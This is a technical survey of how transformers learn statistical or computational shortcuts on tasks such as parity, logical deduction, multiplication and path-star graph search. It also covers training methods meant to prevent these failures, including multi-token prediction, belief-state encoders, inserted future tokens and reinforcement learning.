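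The parity models were trained on strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and their accuracy dropped as the share of ones in the test strings moved away from half. This would happen if the models were counting ones. Among strings of 100 fair bits, fewer than two in 100,000 contain more than 70 ones. An ordinary feed-forward layer has to learn the remainder for each count separately, so it has little chance to learn the right remainder for a count of 80. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. The LSTM made no errors in either test, and neither did a transformer that wrote out the states one by one with its attention biased towards recent tokens.

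A model can start to learn a computational shortcut that is correct for every input and still end up with a statistical one, because the training data covers only some of the counts the computational shortcut relies on. High accuracy on new strings similar to the training data doesn't show which one the model learned.

### Logic problems from two generators

A few months earlier, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) had reported a similar failure in logical deduction. Each problem gives facts about a person, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad". The model must decide whether a further statement follows. The intended algorithm is to apply every rule whose conditions hold, add the conclusions to the facts, and repeat. The problems have up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules and need at most six rounds of deduction.

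They used BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once and here outputs only true or false. They first set its weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten rounds, so a lack of capacity can't explain what happened in training.

They then generated training problems in two ways. Rule-Priority picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. Label-Priority first decides which statements should be true and then picks facts and rules that agree with that decision. Either method can produce any problem in the set, though with different probabilities. Each dataset had 560,000 problems, split between training and testing. These are the accuracies in percent, by the number of rounds of deduction:

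| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-Priority with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

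Training on both kinds of problem helped, but a small change to one of the generators brought accuracy on the hardest problems back down to 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the failure to the number of rules. Adding rules can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so the answer is more often "true" in problems with many rules. It is "true" for 92.7% of Rule-Priority problems with 80 rules. When they balanced the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for most problems, accuracy on six-round Label-Priority problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. The model had therefore been using the number of rules, but balancing closed only about a quarter of the gap to the 99% that a model trained on Label-Priority achieved.

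The rest may come from other features, such as the number of facts or the average length of the rules. Removing them all isn't practical, because combinations of features predict the answer better than any single feature. Balancing one value of one feature required at least 5.5 times as much raw data, while balancing a combination of two required 20 times as much and a combination of three required 56 times as much.

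The BERT model trained on Rule-Priority scored at least 96% on Label-Priority problems of up to three rounds, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that BERT had not learned to reason is too absolute for this model. The accuracies don't show whether it learned a few rounds of the intended algorithm and guessed after that, or used statistical features that worked better on short problems.

### Multiplication and matched fragments

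In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts in larger models. They tested multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two that are next to each other. At the time, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time without further training.

They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and on smaller sets for the other two tasks. It solved nearly all new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on problems with more steps or more numbers to keep track of. The same happened when they trained it to write out its steps. To test whether the intended algorithm would emerge late, they continued training on multiplication for 420,000 steps, which cost $50,000, but the model did not improve on the larger problems.

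To predict which shortcuts a model might pick up, they measured how much a part of the input $X$ reveals about a part of the answer $Y$:

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. The result is 1 if $X$ determines $Y$ and 0 if $X$ and $Y$ are independent. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. For example, 7 × 49 = 343 ends in 3 because 7 × 9 = 63 does. The first digit of a product correlates strongly with the first digits of the factors but also depends on their other digits. GPT-3 learned both patterns, along with others such as the number of trailing zeros. The rule for the last digit is exact, so it never produces an error, but it makes a partly correct product weak evidence that a model can multiply.

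Dziri and colleagues propose that the models match fragments of a problem to calculations from their training data and combine the results. They represented each calculation as a graph of intermediate results and checked how often its parts had appeared in training. These parts had appeared considerably more often when the model's answer was correct than when it was wrong. This is only a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier. The researchers could not examine GPT-3's internal activations to see how it reached an answer.

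The written steps offer more direct evidence. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a problem size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the steps, so the steps as written can't fully account for those answers. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized many products from ordinary text, which gives products far more often than the intermediate steps. These models date from 2023, and their accuracies are now only of historical interest.

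### Chains of additions and subtractions

A more recent experiment identifies one particular shortcut. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chains of equations such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b

The model had to give the value of c immediately, without writing down a or b. All results were taken modulo 23, so that every number stayed a single token. Training problems had up to five equations.

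When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model solved all new problems of the sizes it had trained on, 99% of those with six equations and nearly 90% of those with seven. It seemed to solve the equations one after another. Lin and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from a run on a slightly different problem to measure the effect on the output. The effect of changing a number moved from one equation to the next through successive layers. When they limited each token's attention to the length of one equation, the model failed completely, but it recovered quickly once the attention window included the previous equation's result.

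With shuffled equations, the model got only about 40% of five-equation problems right. Its errors depended heavily on how many equations subtracted a variable, as in b = 3 − a. These are its accuracies in percent on test problems with the equations in order:

| Equations | None subtracts a variable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 83 | 35 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | – |
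| 5 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

A random guess among 23 values is right about 4% of the time, so the model was guessing on five-equation problems with two or more subtracted variables.

This happens because a model can often ignore the variables. In the example above, adding the numbers with their signs as written gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct, so the model doesn't need to know the order of the equations or which depends on which. If the second equation is b = 3 − a instead, then c is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, or 22 modulo 23. Adding the numbers as written no longer works, because the minus sign in the second equation applies to both numbers in the first. In general, a number changes sign once for every later equation in the chain that subtracts a variable, so the model has to know the order of the chain and whether the number of such subtractions is even or odd.

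The model trained on ordered equations did almost equally well however many subtractions there were, which suggests that subtracting a variable is not much harder in itself. But that model had an easier problem, because every variable came from the equation just before it and the model never had to match names. It computes real intermediate results, but its procedure depends on a fixed layout. Similarly, small models in the path-star task could trace an arm if its edges came in order but not if they were shuffled.

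Lin and colleagues then gave three-equation problems to four large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and told them to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine equations with no subtracted variables than on three equations with two, so the number of steps alone can't explain its errors. The shortcut would produce this pattern, but nobody has shown that these models add up the visible numbers internally, and the study had no comparison model trained on ordered equations at that scale.

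Language models may not use a single algorithm even for one sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics", and they classify individual neurons by the answers those neurons make more likely. One neuron favors the tokens "5", "05" and "005", and they classify it by both a digit pattern in the result and a narrow range, from 4 to 6. To add 347 and 285, for example, one group of such neurons could favor answers between 620 and 640, another answers that end in 2, and a third answers with a 3 in the middle. Each group alone would be wrong about most sums, but together they pick out 632. The result is as reliable as column addition if the heuristics cover every combination of digits, but any gaps lead to errors that no single faulty rule explains.

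### Two lookups in a row

Lin and colleagues' model, trained on ordered equations, shows that a transformer can carry out several dependent steps internally. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines what training data this requires. They trained an 8-layer GPT-2 model on made-up facts, each linking two entities by a relation, and on questions that chain two facts. Suppose Ana's employer is Acme and Acme's city is Oslo. Given "Ana, employer, city", the model must answer "Oslo" without mentioning Acme.

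Some facts appeared both alone and in two-step training questions, while others appeared only alone. The model first memorized its training data. Later it could answer new two-step questions if both facts had appeared in other two-step questions during training. Later still, it could answer questions whose first fact had appeared only alone, but it never learned to answer questions whose second fact had appeared only alone.

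To check whether the model found the intermediate entity, Ye and colleagues took its internal state at the first relation in one question and inserted it into another. If the state from "Ana, employer" represents Acme, then inserting it into a question about the founder of someone's school should make the model name Acme's founder. They counted only exact matches. The swap worked in the middle layers once the model had learned to generalize, but almost never while it was still memorizing. This is stronger evidence than high accuracy because a table of memorized questions and answers would not produce the new answer.

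However, the model could use a fact as a second step only if that fact had appeared as the second step of some training question. Training on it as a first step did not help, probably because a transformer has different weights in each layer. The second lookup happens in later layers than the first, so those layers need to learn the fact too. The model could learn to chain facts without training on single facts, but it learned much sooner with them.

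The model could use new facts as first steps when 80% of the facts were of the kind that appeared in chains, but not when only 50% or 30% were. A model that reads from left to right has the same internal state after "Ana, employer" whether or not a second relation follows, so training on single facts already shapes the state that the second lookup will use. This explains why new facts work as first steps but not as second steps. Ye and colleagues call this first-step ability illusory, which seems too harsh, since the model does reach the right answer through the right intermediate entity.

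### What written steps change

Writing the intermediate entity down should remove the difficulty with the second step, because the model can then look up the second fact in the way it learned it. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, tested this by training 12-layer transformers on the same problems with and without written steps. The models learned facts about 1,000 entities, but the training problems that combined facts used only 90% of the entities and the test problems used the other 10%. These are their accuracies on the final answer, in percent, with the most training data:

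| Task | Size | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the entity with the highest or lowest value | 3 entities | 91 | 96 |
| Sort entities by value | 3 entities | 18 | 92 |
| Sort entities by value | 4 entities | 4 | 83 |
| Follow a chain of relations | 2 steps | 0 | 100 |
| Find the one entity that meets every condition | 2 conditions | 0 | 1 |
| Find the one entity that meets every condition | 3 conditions | 0 | 7 |

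The zero for chains of relations agrees with Ye and colleagues' findings, because here neither fact had been part of a chain. With written steps, the model learned these chains within 3,000 training steps. Written steps did not help with the last task, where the model could usually list the entities that met each condition but could not find the one that all the lists shared.

Pengmei and colleagues also fitted a curve to accuracy over the course of training,

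$$A(t) = \frac{L}{1 + (t_0/t)^{c}}$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps, $L$ is the highest accuracy the curve approaches, $t_0$ is the step at which it is halfway there and $c$ sets how steep it is. When sorting with written steps, $t_0$ rose from 55,000 steps for three entities to 118,000 for five. With less than a third as many training problems, it rose from 86,000 to 200,000. The last figure is the end of the training run, so the maximum accuracy of 74% that goes with it is an extrapolation. They liken written steps to a catalyst that replaces one high energy barrier with two lower ones, which is a reasonable description of the curves but does not explain them.

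Midway through training, the models often gave correct answers after writing wrong steps. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the models find a shortcut to the answer before they learn to follow the steps. This is plausible for finding the highest value, which the answer-only model also learned to do. But their measure exaggerates the effect. A model that picks one of three entities at random is right a third of the time whatever steps it writes, and the sorting task gave partial credit for answers but not for steps. The gap between answer and step scores shrank with further training, so how far a model's written steps account for its answers depends partly on how long it has trained.

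### The shortest program that fits

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) proposes a general rule for when a transformer learns the intended algorithm. The paper conjectures that a transformer tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training data, with length measured in a language suited to transformers. It uses RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, the language Frydenlund used for the path-star task. RASP-L has no loops or branches, and each line translates into at most one transformer layer.

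A short program in this language can count from one number to another. It finds the two numbers in the prompt, then keeps adding 1 to the latest output until it reaches the second number. The program works for counts of any length. Transformers trained on counts of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on counts of up to 150.

The conjecture predicts that a transformer will solve longer problems than it trained on if one short program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. A transformer may therefore learn a shortcut because the training data fit a shorter program, such as copying the last entry of a sorted list, or because the intended algorithm has no short program. In the second case, more examples of the same kind won't help, and developers have to change the format of the problem or its written steps. Zhou and colleagues did this for parity and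 addition and report the first strong generalization to longer inputs on these tasks by transformers trained from scratch. They also found that a badly chosen format for the written steps could make a task harder.

This fits the results on parity. Nobody knows a short RASP-L program that computes the parity of a whole string in one pass, but writing the running parity needs only one simple update, which generation repeats for each token. The choice of simplicity measure also matters, since Zhou and colleagues give an example where RASP-L program length predicts the result correctly and polynomial degree does not.

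The conjecture assumes that the model fits its training distribution almost perfectly, so it does not cover shortcuts based on a feature such as the number of rules in a logic problem, which only makes one answer more likely. Zhou and colleagues also classed a task as hard if they could not write a short program for it, but one may still exist. They present the conjecture as a way to predict behavior and do not claim that trained models contain these programs.

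*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) later supported the link with loops. It writes copying, parity and addition, three tasks without a known RASP-L program, as short programs that repeat. It then trains transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. These transformers did better on longer inputs than the standard methods in the comparison.

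The most demanding test concerns a formal version of the conjecture based on C-RASP, a language whose programs compare counts of symbols, with conditions such as "more a's than b's". *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version has strong empirical support but also an apparent counterexample. The counterexample is a version of parity that accepts only strings with an even number of ones, up to a limit of $k$. C-RASP can express this for any $k$ by listing the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), so the conjecture predicts that transformers should generalize to longer strings, but in experiments they fail even at $k = 50$.

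Zetzsche and colleagues respond that the amount of data also matters. They prove that, for two restricted forms of C-RASP, a number of examples exponential in the length of the shortest correct program is enough to identify the right program. For limited parity, the list of even counts grows with $k$, so the bound is exponential in $k$. The length of a program that checks whether a string contains more than $k$ ones grows only with the number of digits in $k$, so the bound is polynomial in $k$. In their experiments, transformers generalized much better on tasks with polynomial bounds.

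The refinement makes the conjecture harder to refute, because a failure can now mean that the model had too little data. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than necessary, and it applies to a learner that checks every possible program in turn. Gradient descent is assumed to need a similar number, and the experiments support this assumption for a few tasks.

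## Training methods meant to prevent the failure

A model that has learned the Clever Hans cheat gains little from more data of the same kind, so researchers have changed how they train the model. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested teacherless training, which mostly fails on larger graphs, and reversing the answer, which requires someone to know in advance which order is easy. Later methods add targets to the training objective, change the network, insert extra tokens into the training text, or let the model learn from its own answers.

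### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the revealed prefix and asks for more. At each position, the model predicts the next $k$ tokens instead of one, usually with a separate output layer, or head, for each. Huang and colleagues use the loss

$$J_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{kT}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[-\log q^{(j)}_{\theta}(x_{t+j}\mid x_{\le t})\right]$$

where $T$ is the length of the sequence, $x_{\le t}$ is everything up to position $t$, and $q^{(j)}_{\theta}$ gives the probabilities from the $j$-th head. Setting $k=1$ gives ordinary next-token training.

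In the earlier example, the edges include 4→8, 8→2 and 2→7, and the answer is 4 8 2 7. After the initial 4, an ordinary model has to predict only the 8. With $k=2$, it also has to predict the 2, and it can't look up the edge from 8 because the 8 is not yet in the prefix. The easiest way to find the 2 is one backward lookup from the target, which is also the first step in finding the 8. All the heads share the same network, so what it learns for predicting the 2 can help it predict the 8.

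The cheat is still possible after this change, because the first head can look up what follows the 8 once the prefix contains it. Multi-token prediction therefore works as Frydenlund recommends, by supplying the missing subtasks without removing the cheat.

Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with 16 million parameters on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With 500,000 training graphs, predicting a single extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. At test time the model used only its first head, so generation worked as usual and cost no more. They also tried the method on Countdown and on 3-SAT, a form of Boolean satisfiability. These are the percentages of test problems solved, by the number of tokens predicted at each position:

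| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

Accuracy on Countdown rises by less than five percentage points even with seven tokens, while accuracy on 3-SAT rises from about 10% to almost 90%. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Each figure averages three runs, and the small reversals, such as the drop in 3-SAT accuracy from three tokens to four, may be noise.

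### A proof for a very small graph

To find out why the extra target helps, Huang and colleagues analyzed graphs with two arms of three nodes. One input lists the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, then the target 0 and the start 3. The answer is 3 6 0, so the model has to find the 6. Their model has two attention layers. The head for the next token reads from the second layer, and the extra head, which has to predict the 0, reads directly from the first.

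The extra head's task is easy because the target always comes just before the start in the input. The first layer therefore learns to copy the preceding token, and it does so at every position. At the 0 in the edge 6→0, for example, it copies the 6. If the target is 0, the second layer can then find it in the edge list and read the 6 stored there. An induction head uses the same two parts but copies the token after the match instead of the one before it.

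Under ordinary training, the first layer gets its gradient only through the second layer, which initially averages over all positions. The 6 is somewhere in the edge list but never in the position just before the start, so the gradient pushes the first layer to attend further back, away from the copying it needs to learn.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The model has no feed-forward parts and keeps information about tokens separate from information about positions. Its first layer can match only positions, not tokens, and finishes learning from the extra target before the second layer starts learning. The proof also shows only that ordinary training starts in the wrong direction, not that it can never recover. Xu and colleagues' small transformer did learn to find the leading node of a four-node arm with that node as its only training target.

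The proof also doesn't fully match the main experiment. On an arm of five nodes, the extra head at the start has to predict the third node, which the query doesn't name, so copying is not enough. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard 8-layer transformer trained on graphs with five arms of five nodes, which suggests that the backward lookup is not limited to the tiny model.

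### From experiments to large models

The form of multi-token prediction that Huang and colleagues study comes from Gloeckle and colleagues, who trained language models with several parallel heads in 2024. Huang and colleagues say the approach substantially improves results on mathematics and coding benchmarks and speeds up generation. Developers have since used it in training large models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash. Others add it to already trained next-token models by fine-tuning them.

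The wide use of multi-token prediction is weak evidence that it prevents shortcuts. Developers value its speed as well as its accuracy, and extra targets can help for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, as they did on Huang's binary tree. DeepSeek-V3 predicts only two tokens at each position, and it makes its extra predictions in sequence instead of in parallel.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan et al., 2025) studies a related problem in small open-ended tasks, where the aim is to produce varied answers that did not appear in training. In one task, the model must name two nodes that share a parent in a graph it has memorized, and then name the parent. A sensible procedure is to choose the parent first and then two of its children. But the parent comes last in the answer, so during ordinary next-token training the model can learn to infer it from the two children without learning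 to choose it first. Teacherless training and diffusion models, which don't have to predict strictly from left to right, did comparatively well at producing diverse and original answers. The tasks are deliberately simple stand-ins for creative work, so the results don't establish how much next-token training limits a large model that writes stories or designs experiments.

### Encoding the answer from both ends

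Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, change the network as well as the targets. Their model has a forward encoder $F$, which reads the beginning of a sequence, and a backward encoder $B$, which reads the end. From the two encodings it predicts the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. For a beginning $x_{1:t}$ and an end $x_{t+k:T}$, the loss is

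$$-\log q_{\text{next}}\bigl(x_{t+1}\mid F(x_{1:t}), B(x_{t+k:T})\bigr) - \log q_{\text{prev}}\bigl(x_{t+k-1}\mid F(x_{1:t}), B(x_{t+k:T})\bigr)$$

and training averages it over all pairs of beginning and end.

Suppose the forward encoder has read the problem statement and the initial 4, and the backward encoder has read only the final 7. The model has to predict the 8 and the 2. It can find the 2 with one backward lookup from the 7, so the backward prediction trains the step that ordinary next-token training leaves out.

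At test time there is no known ending, so the backward encoder gets an empty one and the model generates from left to right as usual. Hu and colleagues prove that if the model predicts perfectly, the forward encoding contains everything needed to produce the rest of the answer. Starting from an empty ending, one can predict the last token, add it to the ending, and repeat back to the beginning, which in the example produces 7, then 2, then 8. The forward encoding stays the same throughout, so it must already contain the information for every token. Hu and colleagues call such an encoding a belief state and show that neither ordinary nor multi-token prediction guarantees one. Like the chain rule, the theorem describes a perfect model and does not establish whether training finds it.

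In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the Belief State Transformer solved graphs with two arms of five nodes, five arms of five, and two arms of 20. Teacherless training had failed on the last of these in every model that Bachmann and Nagarajan tried. All methods had the same data, and the alternatives had at least as much computing power. Removing either the backward encoder or the prediction of the previous token made the model choose an arm at random again. Hu and colleagues also tried to read the answer out of the model's first internal state during training. The last nodes became readable before the first ones, as expected if the model learns to trace the arm back from its target.

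The method takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence length. On a collection of simple children's stories, the original version trained about 15 times more slowly than a standard model and predicted the next token slightly worse. An improved version uses one set of weights for both encoders, samples 2% of the pairs and weights the loss mostly toward ordinary next-token prediction. It matches the standard model's next-token loss but still trains about four times more slowly. The graph results come from the original version, so it is unclear how much of the benefit the improved version keeps.

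### Inserting future tokens into the training text

A simpler option is to rewrite the training data and leave the network and the objective almost unchanged. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduce TRELAWNEY, a method that copies part of the later text to an earlier point and puts special markers around it. The answer 4 8 2 7 might become 4, an opening marker, 2, a closing marker, and then 8 2 7.

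The model must now predict the 2 before it has seen the 8, so it has to work back from the target. It can then find the 8 by looking up what leads to the 2. The inserted nodes never include the leading node, because that would put the hard choice first again, or the target, because it is already in the problem statement. Half of the training examples keep their original form. The model is not penalized for failing to predict the opening marker, since the researchers decide where it goes.

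Thankaraj and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, on 200,000 graphs of each kind. In one version, the copied stretch always came from the same part of the arm. In another, they chose it at random for each example. These are the percentages of correct paths:

| Training and generation | 2 arms of 5 nodes | 5 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 10 |
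|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Same stretch, normal generation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Random stretch, normal generation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Same stretch, model writes it first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 57 |
| Random stretch, model writes it first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 |

On the shorter arms, the model solved the task without writing any inserted nodes at test time. It had learned to do internally the steps that half of its training examples wrote out. With arms of ten nodes, it needed to write the inserted nodes, and only random stretches worked well. Thankaraj and colleagues suggest that the randomness acts as regularization. Another explanation is that random stretches begin at different distances from the target, so the model trains on traces of many lengths, as it does when the training graphs have arms of mixed length.

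Larger models needed less help. After the same training with random stretches, Llama 3.2-3B solved graphs with ten-node arms by normal generation. Ordinary next-token training was enough for it to solve graphs with two and five arms of five nodes. With that training, however, it scored 5% with 20 arms and 50% with ten-node arms. So the original failure on the smallest graphs isn't inevitable for a pretrained model of moderate size, which fits Xu and colleagues' results.

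The method also helped on written traces of Tarjan's algorithm, which finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another. On 15-node graphs, ordinary training gave the right final answer 27% of the time. Random insertion raised this to 48% with normal generation and to 51% when the model first wrote a future step of the trace. On five-node graphs, accuracy changed little because ordinary training already reached 99%.

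The method doesn't improve every task. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred TRELAWNEY's stories when the user specified a future event, but only 40% of the time when the user didn't. Someone also has to decide where to insert the future tokens, which is easy on a path-star graph, where there is only one hard choice, but much harder in ordinary text. Thankaraj and colleagues have tested the method only in small fine-tuning experiments.

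### Writing out the search

An inserted node is a short piece of written reasoning, and a longer piece can remove the hard token altogether. On the path-star task, the backward trace takes the least work because each step is a single lookup. Models learn it quickly, both as a reversed answer and as a chain of thought.

When the easy direction is unknown, a model can write out a search. Depth-first search moves to any neighbor it hasn't visited, and when there is none, it steps back to the node it came from. On the example graph, the model might write 4 5 10 6 10 5 4 8 2 7. It tries the arm that begins with 5, reaches a dead end at 6, returns to the start, then finds the target. No step requires looking ahead, because the model can back out of a wrong arm.

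The price is a longer output. Each wrong arm costs $2(m-1)$ moves there and back. If the arms come in random order, the search tries $(d-1)/2$ wrong ones on average, so the expected number of moves is

$$\frac{d-1}{2}\cdot 2(m-1) + (m-1) = d(m-1)$$

which is one for every edge in the graph. With 20 arms of five nodes, that comes to 80 moves, against four for the backward trace.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that gradient-based training can teach a two-layer transformer this procedure. At every state a correct search can reach, the trained model gives nearly all its probability to valid moves. This holds for every directed graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs with cycles. With $N$ nodes and training time $t$, the worst-case loss falls at least as fast as $t^{-(N-1)/N}$, or roughly $1/t$ on large graphs.

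The result depends heavily on the training setup. Every training graph has the same shape, a short chain leading to a node with several children, and only the labels change. The training text contains a correct depth-first search, and the model gets a target at every step of the main part of that search. Ma and Sojoudi set the first layer by hand to copy the preceding token and don't train it. They also fix part of the second layer and choose its starting weights. The analysis uses gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

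They checked the predictions on graphs with 16 nodes, using 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. The model learned most states quickly, but the last ones, in which the current node also has an edge back to its parent, took about 500 times longer. The measured rates agreed closely with the theory.

The proof therefore covers a case in which continuing from the prefix is harmless. It gives no reason to expect that a model trained only on finished paths would learn the search.

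Ma and Sojoudi also construct deeper transformers that look ahead before each move. A network with $k$ layers can determine whether a neighbor is within $2^{k-3}$ edges of the target, or 32 edges with eight layers. Xu and colleagues' 8-layer model, trained from scratch, failed at arms of five nodes. The comparison is loose because the construction uses bidirectional attention. Still, it suggests that transformers may learn far less from final answers than they can represent.

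### Learning from the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model predicts each token from a prefix it generated itself rather than from the correct answer. A program checks the complete answer, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. If the model chooses the wrong arm, it gets no reward even if it follows that arm perfectly, so edge lookup alone is no longer rewarded.

This seems to remove the problem, but the learning signal may be no better than before. Suppose that the reward is 1 for the single correct answer $r$ and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is then just the probability of the correct answer, and its gradient is

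$$\nabla_\theta\, q_\theta(r\mid p) = q_\theta(r\mid p)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(r\mid p)$$

The last factor is the gradient of ordinary next-token training on the correct answer. A model that has learned the cheat already predicts every later node, so only the leading node's gradient remains, multiplied by the model's chance of success, about $1/d$. On average, reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model in the same direction as training on the leading node alone, but more weakly. With that training, accuracy stays at chance on arms of five or more nodes, at least in small models. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* reports the same difficulty across graphs of several sizes.

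A low success rate is also a problem on tasks with many choices. A model that guesses at ten junctions, each with two exits, receives a reward about once in a thousand attempts.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, took models that had learned the shortcut on path-star graphs and trained them further with several methods. REINFORCE, which makes rewarded answers more likely, never raised accuracy above $1/d$, and neither did RPO, a variant of DPO. DPO itself, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the probability of both and ended at 0% accuracy.

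Zhou and colleagues think the failures occur because a transformer has trouble unlearning the shortcut. The gradient above suggests another reason, at least for REINFORCE. Even if the model could unlearn the shortcut, it would get no new information about how to find the leading node.

Two other methods, Q♯ and an earlier one called CD, came close to perfect accuracy. They leave the original model as it is and train a second model to estimate how likely each possible next token is to lead to a reward. If $v$ is the chance of a correct answer when the original model continues from token $y$, Q♯ chooses $y$ with a probability proportional to

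$$q_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\bigl(1 - v + v\,e^{1/\eta}\bigr)$$

where $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $x$ is everything written so far and $\eta$ controls how closely the result stays to that model. With five arms, the original model gives each leading node a probability of 1/5. Because it follows any arm without error, $v$ is 1 for the right leading node and 0 for the others. At $\eta = 0.1$, the setting that Zhou and colleagues use for most of their mathematics experiments, the right node gets a weight of about 22,000 against 1 for each of the others, and the method chooses it more than 99.9% of the time.

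The second model still has to learn which arm leads to the target. A likely reason it learns this more easily is that the standard Q♯ procedure trains it on many prefixes of each generated answer, which gives it short versions of the problem as well as long ones. With the target 7 and the prefix 4 5 10, one lookup shows that the arm ends at 6, so the reward will be 0. With the prefix 4 5, it takes two lookups. The model also can't predict the reward from the prefix alone, because whether an arm is right depends on the target. Zhou and colleagues haven't tested this explanation.

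The method works around the shortcut without removing it, and it requires running a second model during generation. On school mathematics problems, adding a second model with a billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69% to 78%, but on harder competition problems accuracy rose by less than two points.

Reinforcement learning is more promising when the model can write intermediate steps before it answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyzes this for parity. The model is trained on a mix of short answers, which give only the parity, and long answers, which include the steps. After next-token training, the model guesses on the short answers and is right half the time. A method called STaR then trains the model on the correct answers it generates. The paper proves that the first round of STaR amounts to next-token training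 on the same two kinds of answer in different proportions.

If the long answers are always correct and make up a share $s$ of the original data, their share of the rewarded answers is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)/2} = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

so 10% becomes about 18%. The reward makes the model write out its reasoning more often, but only because the model already does so some of the time. A path-star model trained only on forward answers has no such habit to reinforce. A large pretrained model might, which is a good reason not to assume that REINFORCE would fail on it in the same way.

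### Would a model notice the wrong arm?

Another approach is to teach the model to recognize its mistakes. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to find paths through a fixed graph. The prompt named only the start and the target, so the models had to learn the graph from example paths. The training data also included paths that begin correctly but then step between two unconnected nodes, with a special abort token after the bad step. Only the abort token counts towards the loss on these examples, so they don't train the model to make that step. When the model produces the token during a test, an external program discards the attempt and starts again.

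On random graphs, the larger model returned valid paths 98.9% to 99.7% of the time with this training and 95.0% to 98.3% without it. The model needed fewer than 1.1 attempts on average. On Countdown, the same method raised the success rate by about eight percentage points, though the model still failed on 51% of problems and averaged 3.7 attempts.

Feng and colleagues also checked how the model detects a bad step. After an invalid move, the model gave the abort token a probability of 99%. When they stopped it from attending to the previous node, that probability fell below 1%. The model had learned to compare the last two nodes, as the training examples required.

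A path-star model that chooses the wrong arm still follows only edges that exist, so an abort token trained this way has no invalid step to flag. The maze experiments show this limit. The abort token cut the share of returned paths that crossed a wall from 22.5% to 13.7%, but 20% to 23% of paths still ended in the wrong place, about as many as before.

On the random graphs, the outside program also rejected any path that didn't end at the target. The same check would catch a wrong arm on a path-star graph, but the model would have to find the right arm by trial and error, with no help from the abort token. If it picked among five arms at random, it would need five attempts on average, and about 11% of the time it would still not have found the right arm after ten.

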